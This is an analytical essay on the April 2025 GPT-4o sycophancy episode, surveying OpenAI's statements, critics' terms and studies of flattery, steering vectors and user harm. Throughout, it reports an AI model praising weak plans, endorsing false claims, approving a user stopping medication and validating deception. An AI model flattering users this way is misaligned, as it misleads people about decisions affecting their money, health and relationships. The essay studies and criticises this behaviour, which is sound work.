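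Other passages describe a good adviser. OpenAI asks the model to behave like a "conscientious employee" who doesn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant". The model may push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests, but should respect the user's final decision. In one sample exchange, a user admits to being bad at drawing faces. OpenAI rejects the reply "I bet you're better than you think" as "overly optimistic, and thus unhelpful", and approves one that suggests practising a single feature at a time.

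OpenAI wrote that the assistant should not agree with users "all the time", but did not specify how often is too often. The amount of praise doesn't determine whether a reply is acceptable either. In the McRib haiku example, the approved reply contains more praise than the rejected one, but passes because it also mentions that the haiku lacks the syllable pattern.

Another example is harder to follow. A user shares a short definition of the electoral college and adds, "I feel like it's kind of bad." OpenAI labels one rejected reply "sycophantic" for calling the definition great, although that contradicts the user. Another rejected reply agrees that the definition is lacking and tells the user that their point "makes sense", but OpenAI faults it only for being unconstructive. The labels are reasonable if the user wrote the definition and was being modest, but the example doesn't make clear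 whether that was the case. Two careful testers could therefore disagree about which reply is sycophantic.

A threshold might require the model to name the most serious flaw in at least 95 of 100 weak business plans. There are good reasons to keep such figures out of the Model Spec. The right amount of criticism depends on the work, a quota would encourage the model to invent faults, and the people who write the tests can set the thresholds instead. But in April the release process did not include a sycophancy test, so there was no threshold for judging whether the model met the description of a good adviser.

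The neighbouring rule against lying is easier to apply. It covers leaving out information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth", which plainly includes the $4,000 loss and arguably excludes a haiku's syllable count. But OpenAI limited the rule to information withheld deliberately, which raises the same difficulty as "disingenuous". A tester can see that a reply omits the loss, but not whether the model omitted it on purpose.

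### Taste or defect

OpenAI offered a choice of personalities on 29 April, and on 2 May it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. Neither announcement mentioned the other remedy. The two are compatible in practice, but they rest on different ideas of what went wrong. If sycophancy is a mismatch with users' tastes, the April update was a problem only for the users who disliked it, and they needed another option. If sycophancy is a defect, OpenAI should have withheld the update even if every user had liked it.

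The best argument for presets is OpenAI's point that no one default personality could match the tastes of all its 500 million weekly users, who live in very different cultures and circumstances. Suppose, for illustration, that warmth runs from 0 to 10, and that half of users want a 2 and half want an 8. Any single default between those values would be an average of 3 points from what users want. A default of 5 would be 3 points off for everyone, while a default of 2 would suit half of users and be 6 points off for the rest. Offering two presets, at 2 and 8, would suit everyone.

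Presets also respect people's right to decide how they are spoken to, in keeping with the Model Spec's goals of letting users customise the tool and not "being paternalistic". They make the manner visible too, so someone who has picked an encouraging personality knows to discount the encouragement, whereas users of the April update had not asked for any. A company that can offer warmth as an option also has less reason to train it into the default.

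This argument works for preferences, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* paraphrased OpenAI as conceding that one personality could not meet users' "needs", which can differ from their preferences. Suppose the scale measures how many of a plan's serious flaws ChatGPT mentions. Half of users might prefer to hear none, but leaving the flaws out would not stop the candle entrepreneur's savings from running out.

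The case for blocking a launch rests on that difference. Users can tell whether emoji irritate them, but not whether "This is brilliant" leaves out a monthly loss, so their approval is poor evidence on the more important question. Other people also bear some of the consequences. When ChatGPT encourages a user's anger at a relative, it affects someone who did not choose a preset. A personality that validates everything may also appeal most to some of the people it could harm most, such as someone in a manic episode. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said he was "pretty stunned" that serious behaviour problems had not already been grounds for blocking a launch.

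However, letting a few employees block a release means they decide which models hundreds of millions of people can use, partly by "judgment and taste". They could mistake a style they dislike for a fault. The risk is smaller if OpenAI blocks releases for problems that others can check, such as false statements and missing warnings, and lets users choose whether they want jokes and exclamation marks.

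The word "personality" made that line harder to draw. On 2 May, OpenAI listed personality among the possible reasons to stop a launch. *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, a later OpenAI help page, defined it as "the style and tone ChatGPT uses" and said that changing it would not affect ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules. Under the later definition, whether ChatGPT readily mentions the $4,000 loss is not part of its personality, and no preset should change it. OpenAI could test this by giving the candle plan to every preset. The wording should differ, but every response should mention the loss. Even then, a cheerful preset might put the figure after six lines of congratulations, and the Model Spec gave no guidance on how prominent a warning must be.

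The hardest case is a user who openly asks for flattery, because users could override the April 2025 Model Spec's rule against sycophancy with an explicit request. That seems right for a poem to cheer oneself up, but the user who pretended to have an eating disorder also made an explicit request. The passage about the conscientious employee, which users could not override, would have supported a refusal, though OpenAI wrote there only that the model "may" push back.

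## How users and commentators described the failure

Users and journalists described the April update more bluntly than OpenAI did, mostly with old insults for a person who flatters someone more powerful. The insults overlap in meaning but refer to different faults, and some are aimed at OpenAI or at the users who enjoyed the praise rather than at the model.

### Yes-men, suck-ups and glazing

Some of the insults are about servility. The crudest is Engadget's headline, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, wrote of "fawning deference". A Reddit user quoted in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) complained that ChatGPT was "blatantly just sucking up to the users". People suck up to someone who can reward them. Users could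 not reward ChatGPT during a conversation, but their approval did earn a reward in training, so the phrase fits training better.

Calling a chatbot a "yes-man" is closer to accusing it of cowardice, because a yes-man is a subordinate who is afraid to contradict the boss. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) called ChatGPT a "sycophantic yes-man unable to offer intelligent criticism". Willison told Goldman it was "like having a digital yes-man available 24/7", and worried that people would base important decisions on advice meant only to make them feel good. A yes-man doesn't have to give compliments. If ChatGPT had only told the candle entrepreneur "That should work", nobody would have called it glazing, but the reply would still have left out the $4,000 monthly loss.

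Some commentators complained that the model's flattery was excessive. Zvi Mowshowitz titled his first newsletter post on the update "GPT-4o Is An Absurd Sycophant". Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, called it "the chatgpt glazing update", using slang for excessive praise, in a post quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. Leahy said anecdotally that strangers were sending him at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" per day as before. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that this was not clearly bad. Mowshowitz answered that it might be harmless if the new theories were as good as the old ones, but he was confident that they were not.

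Other critics objected to the model's insincerity. Willison wrote on 29 April that the update had caused GPT-4o to "disingenuously praise anything the user said". OpenAI made the same criticism in its first post.

Those who alleged manipulation usually blamed OpenAI. The Reddit user who complained of sucking up titled the post "OpenAI is psychologically manipulating their users via ChatGPT". Clement Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, shared it and added that people "don't talk enough about manipulation risks". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one user called the release "digital snake oil" and suspected that OpenAI flattered people so that they would come to depend on ChatGPT and eventually pay for it. The phrase implies deliberate deception, a much more serious accusation than carelessness, but the user offered no evidence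 of intent.

A few people blamed other users. The Reddit post also compared the new ChatGPT to "crack cocaine" for narcissists who want their thoughts validated, though its author was worried about a friend with relationship problems who didn't fit that description. On OpenAI's forum, a man who had put a lot of "soul" into his work with ChatGPT thought its replies might be genuine. He wanted the programmers to leave the model alone and work on themselves.

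### A trained people pleaser or a bug

Emmett Shear, OpenAI's former interim chief executive, explained the failure in terms of character. On 27 April he wrote that developers give models a mandate to be "a people pleaser at all costs". He argued that training turns models into suck-ups because they have this mandate and no privacy in which to work out how to be "both honest and polite". "People pleaser" can invite sympathy, since it usually describes someone who can't bear disapproval, whereas "suck-up" is contemptuous.

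Tact helps explain what Shear meant by privacy. A tactful friend of the candle entrepreneur first thinks that the plan will fail, then looks for a kind way to say so. GPT-4o wrote its reply without reasoning separately first, so if training rewards only pleasing text, the model has little room for that unwelcome first thought.

If Shear is right, models that reason privately before they answer should flatter less. Goedecke tried a rough test of this by asking o3, an OpenAI model that reasons this way, for frank criticism of his personality. Its criticism was mostly about how he used AI, such as changing the subject abruptly, and he was not very impressed. The result is weak evidence either way. Goedecke believed that OpenAI had not trained o3 to flatter, so even harsh criticism would not have shown that private reasoning was responsible.

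Shear thought the problem went beyond OpenAI. According to VentureBeat, he called sycophancy "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls" and insisted that the same thing was happening at Microsoft's Copilot. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which supports the view that the fault is general. But the amount of flattery can't be inevitable, since OpenAI used A/B tests throughout this period and only the April update caused an outcry.

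OpenAI's staff had publicly used Shear's term, "people pleaser", to describe the fault two months before the company released the worst example of it. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*, members of the model behaviour team told The Verge in February 2025 that they wanted to make ChatGPT less of a "people pleaser" and remove "empty praise". A pseudonymous X user, @signulll, joked that people had asked for "less of a yes man" and that OpenAI had gone "full steam in the opposite direction".

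Willison's term, "AI personality bug", requires no theory of what a model is trying to do. A bug enters the software with a particular version, has a cause that engineers can look for, and is the company's responsibility to fix. Treating the failure as a bug also makes explanations easy to test, and Willison soon had to drop his theory about the system prompt. He still wanted OpenAI to publish its system prompts, as Anthropic does, so that outsiders would not have to extract them by trickery.

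Willison was willing to describe chatbots in human terms. In 2023 he wrote that "ChatGPT lies to people", called this a serious bug, and argued that warning people mattered more than finding the most precise term. In 2025 he again mixed technical and human terms, using "bug" for the problem OpenAI had to fix and "yes-man" for the behavior users had to watch out for.

The word "bug" suggests that software is not doing what its makers built it to do. That is only half true of the April update, which violated the Model Spec but behaved as its reward signals had trained it to. Restoring the previous version usually removes a new bug, but here it did not get rid of the flattery.

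### A dark pattern or a training error

Goedecke called sycophancy "the first LLM 'dark pattern'" because constant praise leads people to spend more time talking to a model. A dark pattern is a design that tricks users into doing something they would rather not do. His examples are a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel, and a price that rises on the way to the checkout.

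Goedecke's most interesting argument is that the harm flattery does can send users back to the chatbot for more. Someone whom ChatGPT has called a genius might publish a "groundbreaking" essay that readers ignore. Someone else might leave a partner who doesn't seem to understand them as well as the chatbot does. Both are then unhappy, and the easiest place to find comfort is the chatbot that misled them. Goedecke compares this to sending new religious converts from door to door, where strangers' rudeness drives them back to the church. If he is right, a company that measures daily visits would record the increased use as a success.

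Readers on the forum Hacker News objected that a dark pattern has to be intentional. Goedecke replied that sycophancy is largely deliberate, and that intention doesn't matter, because a user who can't unsubscribe doesn't care whether the button is broken or the company disabled it. The second reply doesn't fit his definition of a dark pattern, in which designers set out to trick people. If he drops intention from the definition, the April update can be both a bug and a dark pattern, and he and Willison hardly disagree.

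A company's intention still matters for predicting what it will do next. It will usually remove an accidental fault once someone finds it, but it has a reason to bring a profitable one back in a less obvious form. Goedecke expected the commercial incentives to outlast the rollback. Esben Kran, who helped develop DarkBench, a test for dark patterns in language models, also treated the episode as an early warning in VentureBeat's *Darkness rising*, saying that the pursuit of profit and engagement may lead developers to tolerate sycophancy.

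Lambert also started from competition, comparing OpenAI to Netflix, which regularly names YouTube and TikTok as rivals for people's time. He listed Character.AI and Meta AI among ChatGPT's main competitors. Extra conversation costs OpenAI money in computing, but in his view ChatGPT's biggest advantage is how many people use it, so the company has to protect that use, and a more appealing personality is one way to do it.

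Lambert thought OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had improved its tests, but he did not conclude that it had set out to flatter people. He describes training on human preferences as a craft that needs "a qualitative eye, deep intuition, and bold stances", and thinks the best models are often the ones closest to going too far. In the ChinaTalk interview *The AI Attention War*, he explained that the craft was getting harder because reinforcement learning gives developers much less control over details than editing training data by hand, where they can delete a phrase they dislike, such as "as a language model".

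He also suggested that OpenAI's staff might have underestimated the fault because people at AI companies often use carefully written prompts or more advanced versions of a model, so they rarely see what ordinary users see.

The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, was not reassured. He said Altman had just hired a senior executive who, by his account, had built much of what Facebook uses to hold users' attention. He argued that even if OpenAI had pulled back, someone else would not, and Lambert agreed that someone would obviously try it. Lambert added that researchers who sincerely believe in their mission may not notice how far their leaders steer them by "setting strong narratives". This weakens the argument from staff sincerity, because employees can work towards retention without ever thinking about it.

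### Whether people object to flattery or only to bad flattery

In Goedecke's view, the April update "isn't good at being sycophantic", at least for jaded engineers, because its flattery was too heavy to seem sincere. He thought the average user might well love the validation, and he did not take the backlash as evidence that people dislike sycophantic AI.

In one of the exchanges that users shared, Josh Whiton asked ChatGPT to estimate his IQ, writing in deliberately ungrammatical, misspelled English. According to VentureBeat, it guessed 130 to 145 and added that comparing him to most people "almost insults the quality of mind you're aiming to develop". Such excessive flattery fails because the user can see that he has done nothing to earn it.

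Later experiments also support Goedecke. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study in which participants rated sycophantic replies as more trustworthy than balanced ones and were more likely to want to use the flattering model again. They could not tell the two kinds apart and considered both equally neutral. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The reply described the deception as "unconventional" but apparently rooted in a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It approved of the user's lying without using the word "genius" or an exclamation mark. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* likewise reports that people liked what such chatbots told them, even though the advice could make them less likely to apologise.

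But many complaints from 2025 were about whether users could rely on ChatGPT, rather than about clumsiness. SiliconANGLE notes that Reddit users were complaining of a "praise bias" at the start of the year, months before the update, because they found it impossible to get critical feedback. @signulll described a sister with no technical background who was finding it hard to trust ChatGPT any more. This is a second-hand anecdote about one person, but she was not one of Goedecke's jaded engineers. A user on OpenAI's forum, who imagined ChatGPT calling someone "a culinary demigod" for making a sandwich, felt that such praise made the AI seem less thoughtful and was reluctant to rely on it for support.

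These people complained that they could no longer learn anything from GPT-4o's praise. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 business ideas are good. A candid adviser praises 18 of the good ones and, by mistake, eight of the 80 weak ones, so an idea they praise has a 69 per cent chance (18 in 26) of being good. A sycophantic adviser praises all 20 good ideas and 76 of the weak ones, so their praise raises the chance only from 20 per cent to 21. Goedecke found that GPT-4o always estimated a user's IQ at 130 or 135, so its estimates didn't measure differences in users' intelligence.

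If the sycophantic adviser used sober language, its praise would be just as uninformative, but a user who mistook it for the candid adviser would think the idea had a 69 per cent chance of being good. Lambert described this uncertainty in ChinaTalk, where he recalled wondering whether his teething puppy was up at 2 a.m. because her teeth hurt or because she wanted to play. He expected a chatbot to agree if he suggested teeth, and said of that answer, "I guess I feel better, but is it true?"

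Goedecke was therefore probably right about what set off the backlash, since people can complain only about flattery they notice. He was less convincing about what they disliked, because many wanted an honest opinion, and subtle flattery would deprive them of that too. He later warned that sycophancy can even involve disagreeing with the user. For example, a chatbot might quibble over the candle entrepreneur's label design and let her win the argument, which would leave her more confident in the plan than simple praise would.

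### What Reddit users noticed and did

The largest study of such complaints is *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026). The researchers searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for posts from July to December 2025, well after the rollback, and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users. They read selected discussions closely to identify themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was in the whole collection.

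About 9.96 per cent of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.46 per cent expressed negative ones. About 1.29 per cent described a loss of trust, and 7.97 per cent concerned custom instructions for reducing sycophancy.

The researchers acknowledge that these percentages are rough. A word list can easily count a sarcastic "Great, another compliment" as positive, so the half-point lead for positive feeling means very little. The 73 search terms included "flattery" and "sycophantic", but also "letter", "press" and "conversation", which would match posts on other subjects.

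The study also cannot show what ChatGPT's users as a whole think. Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than most people, and those who post about sycophancy have usually noticed it. People who believe the praise have no reason to join the discussion, and those who enjoy it may not bother. The sample includes August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and many of its admirers protested. A figure of 10 per cent of discussions on one forum therefore cannot be read as 10 per cent of users, and collecting more posts from the same forum would not change that.

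The study is much more useful for the methods users described for detecting sycophancy. Some looked for stock openings such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Others tested ChatGPT on things they already knew. One startup founder fed it flawed business logic, got approval every time, and called the chatbot a "'yes man' Golem". Users also gave the same prompt to rival chatbots, or reworded a question to see whether the answer changed. The last two methods are the most reliable, because they don't require the user to know the right answer.

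Many users who noticed the problem changed how they phrased their questions. One recommended asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of mentioning a suspected allergy, so that the question did not reveal which answer the user wanted. Another found that instructions beginning with "Be" made ChatGPT's replies more matter-of-fact than those beginning with "You are". Some trained themselves to skip the compliments, and others switched to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

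Users noticed the flattery more reliably than they explained it. One blamed the system prompt's line about matching the user's "vibe", though OpenAI had ruled out that explanation months earlier. Another remembered the April release as objective and thought the flattery had begun after May. That is nearly the reverse of what happened, unless they meant the version in use in early April.

Losing trust in ChatGPT could be painful. One user, tired of being told they were always right, wrote, "I'm not always correct, and I can't trust its evaluation." (The researchers paraphrased all quotations to protect people's identities.) ChatGPT's praise had convinced another user that a project would succeed, but the user gave it up after learning from someone else that ChatGPT flattered everyone. Learning that the praise was worthless did not show whether the project was good or bad.

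### Users who defended validation

Some people valued what others called sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues found this especially among users dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some reported that ChatGPT's support had helped them recognise abuse or get through an autistic meltdown, and some credited it with saving their lives. One compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychologist Carl Rogers's term for a therapist's acceptance of a client. A user on OpenAI's forum claimed that ChatGPT had given them better therapy than many human therapists, and found that it would challenge people who asked it to.

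The researchers conclude that developers should adjust a model's agreeableness to the situation rather than try to eliminate sycophancy entirely. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because it consists of people's own accounts of feeling better, with no comparison to a supportive chatbot that was also candid. Rogers's principle does not settle the matter either, because a therapist can accept a client without endorsing everything the client believes.

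Much of what these users defended may not have been sycophancy. A mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people that seeking support took immense courage. That message is warm but also reasonable, since asking for help is often hard and usually wise. In April, ChatGPT had used almost the same words to congratulate someone on stopping their medication.

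## What the language of character explained and what it hid

Words like "suck-up" and "disingenuous" imply things about ChatGPT that researchers can partly check. A suck-up flatters, agrees and encourages out of one disposition, so the word implies that the different kinds of bad reply in April had a common source. "Disingenuous" implies that the replies did not match the model's own assessment. Both words also imply that the behavior is a fault even when the user enjoys it.

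### One disposition or several

Someone who praises every poem the boss writes is unlikely to tell the boss that an angry email is a mistake. People expect the two failings together because they attribute them to the same trait. Those who called ChatGPT a sycophant could similarly predict that if it called a silly business idea "genius", it would probably also encourage a user's anger or an impulsive decision, and OpenAI confirmed that it did both.

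*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study published in Nature, supports part of this prediction. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, including a 2024 version of GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested the original and warm versions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher on all four tasks, by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the size of the gap depended on what else the user wrote.

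| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief | 11 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The researchers also trained three of the models on curt, emotionally neutral rewrites of the same replies. These models ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. A general loss of ability doesn't explain them either. Apart from the smallest model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

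Training these models to use a friendlier style also made them agree with more false claims, which nobody had taught them to do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from. If so, words for human character may fit a chatbot because it learned to write from people in whom warmth and agreement go together. The result also counts against treating personality as only style, an assumption for which the paper cites OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT personalities. But most of the questions had definite answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about anger or rash decisions. The models also learned from example replies, whereas OpenAI had used people's ratings.

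Other evidence comes from inside models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations over replies that show a trait and subtract the average over replies that don't:

*v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)*.

The resulting direction, *v*, tracks the trait. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. This technique is called steering. In 2025 Anthropic published work on "persona vectors", which are directions of this kind for character traits, including sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) credits that work with automating the method so that developers can monitor and adjust sycophancy at scale.

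If one adjustment can make a model more or less sycophantic, "sycophantic" is more than a loose metaphor. But sycophancy may still not be a single trait, because one persona vector can combine separate behaviours. Suppose praise and agreement have directions *p* and *a*, at right angles to each other. If half of the example replies contain praise and the other half contain agreement, the subtraction that produces the persona vector gives *v = (p + a)/2*. Adding *v* strengthens both behaviours, even though the model could show either without the other.

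Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for separate directions for warranted agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise. They used sums and simple facts, and varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply praised the user. If a user thought 18 − 12 was 5, for example, a reply could agree, call the user brilliant, or do both. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. By the 25th layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model, the directions for warranted and sycophantic agreement had a similarity of only 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout the network. Steering one behaviour barely changed the other two, and the pattern held in two smaller models.

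A model could therefore stop complimenting users and still endorse false claims. However, the researchers inserted the praise themselves and didn't distinguish earned from unearned praise. Their direction may track complimentary wording more than a tendency to overrate people's work, which was the more serious complaint in April. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of users' work. It argues that open praise and quieter validation reflect the same tendency to flatter and affirm.

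The answer may also vary from model to model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving up a correct fact with adopting a user's opinion. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise factual sycophancy from a model's activations, then tested it on opinions. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random candid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Google's Gemma, the score fell only from 0.98 on facts to 0.91 on opinions, but in Meta's Llama it fell from 0.91 to 0.61. Adjusting Llama's activations along two separate directions cut opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a single combined direction. Both models are small, and the researchers acknowledge that unnoticed differences between their two sets of conversations may have affected the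 results.

Separate mechanisms can still have a common cause. A reward for pleasing users could strengthen several tendencies at once, just as a poor diet can lead to both gout and tooth decay, which need different treatments. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 89 per cent of the experts agreed that training on human preferences was the main cause of sycophancy, though they disagreed about which behaviours counted. They tended to recognise sycophancy towards a person only when it was open, but openness made almost no difference to whether they recognised sycophancy towards a user's opinions.

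In April, the word "sycophant" was useful for predicting what else might be wrong with the model, but less useful for working out how to fix it, because removing the praise that everyone recognised might leave the other problems in place.

### Whether the praise was insincere

A person is insincere if they say one thing and think another. Nobody can look up a model's private opinion of a candle business, so researchers compare its reply with something other than that opinion.

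One option is the answer that the model gives when the user has expressed no view. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a multiple-choice question as known only if the model answers it correctly and does so again when the options swap places. The sycophancy rate is then

*(known questions that a wrong opinion changes) / (all known questions)*.

For example, if a model could answer 400 questions correctly but switched to a wrong answer on 60 of them after the user voiced a wrong opinion, the rate would be 15 per cent. In all three models tested, the rate was higher when the user voiced wrong opinions over several rounds than in a single round.

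Ignorance can't explain these errors, but they needn't be insincere either. A model might treat the user's opinion as evidence, as a sensible person would. Ye and colleagues describe a definition that allows for this, under which only a shift larger than the evidence justifies is sycophantic. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that the answer is A and not B, and a user who is right 70 per cent of the time says B. The odds on A should fall from 9 to 1 to

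*9 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 3.9 to 1*,

or 79 per cent. It would be reasonable for the model to sound less certain, but not for it to switch to B.

When the model that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied agreed with a false claim, its output could look just like its agreement with a true one. But the activations in its middle layers differed enough to tell the two apart almost perfectly, so the network carried information about the user's mistake that did not appear in the reply. This comes closer to a gap between thinking and saying, though the information isn't necessarily a belief that the model was hiding. The researchers leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to dishonesty.

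All of this concerns facts, whereas the critics who called ChatGPT disingenuous were mostly objecting to its praise. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that social sycophancy, which includes excessive praise and validation, need not involve any change in the model's underlying judgment. To look for a gap between praise and judgment, a researcher can request feedback on the same work with and without a hint about the user's feelings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with arguments, mathematical work and poems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Leaving out ties, the feedback was more positive with the hint than without it 95 per cent of the time when the user claimed to like the work, 80 per cent when the user claimed to have written it, and 2 per cent when the user claimed to dislike it. Whether a user likes a poem doesn't change its quality, so at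 least part of this feedback was not an assessment of the poem.

OpenAI applied "disingenuous" only to the responses, so a defender of the word could drop the claim about thoughts and say that it describes the responses' effect on the reader. A user takes "This is brilliant" for a considered verdict and is misled, whatever went on inside the network. Ye and colleagues mention a 2026 classification that similarly treats sycophancy as a form of deception because it may lead users to false beliefs. This reading needs no theory of machine minds, but it is too broad, because an honest mistake also misleads the reader and nobody would call it disingenuous.

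The flattering reply is distinctive because it reads as a judgment of the plan but depends on the user's hopes. Testers can check for this by changing the hopes and keeping the plan the same, without settling what a model believes. In this limited sense OpenAI's word was probably accurate, though the evidence is indirect because these experiments used other models.

### Whether flattery is a fault when people like it

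The most detailed evidence on how flattery affects people who enjoy it comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they approved of users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

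Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how sycophantic replies changed these ratings compared with non-sycophantic ones.

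| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), whose preprint covers the first and third experiments, found that rated quality was 9 per cent higher in both. They also found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute, which may be partly why participants felt less need to apologise.

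A friendly style made no significant difference to how strongly participants believed they were in the right or how much they wanted to make amends. This counts against the view that flattery is a fault of tone. Training a model to sound warm may make it agree more, as the Oxford experiment found, but a neutral tone doesn't make that agreement safer.

*Simanaitis Says (2026)*, a blog, quotes a letter to Science in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questions the study's human baselines, such as highly rated online comments. Meng's doubt matters for the 49 per cent figure, because the comments that Reddit users vote to the top may be harsher than a friend's advice. It matters less for the experiments with participants, which compared two kinds of reply. A bigger problem with those experiments is that the comparison reply in the imagined disputes sided against the participant, so part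 of the effect may come from criticism making people more contrite. The study also measured intentions immediately after one exchange, not whether anybody later apologised.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a fairer comparison for this purpose, between a sycophantic chatbot that supports the user's views and a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. Both have the same instructions on tone. The main finding, stated in the title, is a harm that users could hardly report by rating individual replies.

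Naveed and Fain also compared accuracy with approval. They tested a default version of GPT-5.4-mini and three versions with system prompts that made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer to a factual question, the objective version ended up correct 82 per cent of the time, the default version 60 per cent, the mildly sycophantic version 45 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 per cent. Without pressure, all four scored about the same on a general knowledge test.

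Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default. Participants changed their minds at similar rates in all four groups, but their confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 4 per cent with the default.

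Naveed and Fain caution that they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The prompts also didn't vary tone separately from agreement, so the objective version may have sounded colder. Even so, a developer who relied on the participants' ratings would have rejected a version that was 22 points more accurate under pressure.

In a further test, 198 people wrote emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails were about equally good in every group. Flattery apparently did these writers no harm, which is a problem for the view that it is always a fault.

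The best answer is that a character fault is a lasting tendency rather than a single bad outcome. An adviser who overpraises a complaint about headphones (one of the study's two writing tasks) does little harm. But the same adviser may later see the candle plan, and the client can't tell in advance which opinion they will need to rely on. This is a stronger argument against the tendency than against any one compliment.

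### Flattery, obsequiousness and servility

Aristotle treated flattery as a vice that undermines friendship and good advice. He called the flatterer a *kolax*, someone who pleases others for his own advantage. He used a different word, usually translated as "obsequious", for someone who tries to please everybody without seeking gain. "Obsequious" fits ChatGPT better, because the software doesn't benefit from a customer's money or favour. OpenAI did stand to gain from users who came back, so the company could be called a flatterer in Aristotle's sense, but only if it pleased users for that purpose.

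In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, the philosophers Eisikovits and Turner approach sycophancy through the protests of August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. They write that many subscribers had become attached to its "enthusiastically agreeable tone" and missed an "ingratiating robotic companion". To ingratiate oneself is to win someone's favour, which is close to what Aristotle's flatterer does. But Eisikovits and Turner define sycophancy as a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which doesn't require a motive.

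"Servile" is harder to apply. A post on a Bowdoin College research site compares chatbots to Uriah Heep, the clerk in Charles Dickens's *David Copperfield*, whose "falsely-servile" nature exploits people's enjoyment of praise. The comparison is literary rather than philosophical, but it helps separate two meanings of the word. Heep feigns servility to hide his ambition. A person who is sincerely servile gives up respect they are owed, so calling them servile criticises how they treat themselves.

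Both meanings assume a self that has either ambitions to hide or dignity to lose. The replies users shared in April aren't evidence that ChatGPT had either. "Servile" can still describe the manner of those replies, just as "cheerful" can describe a tune without implying that the tune is happy. Anyone who means more than that must first argue that the model has a self.

### Objections to the vocabulary

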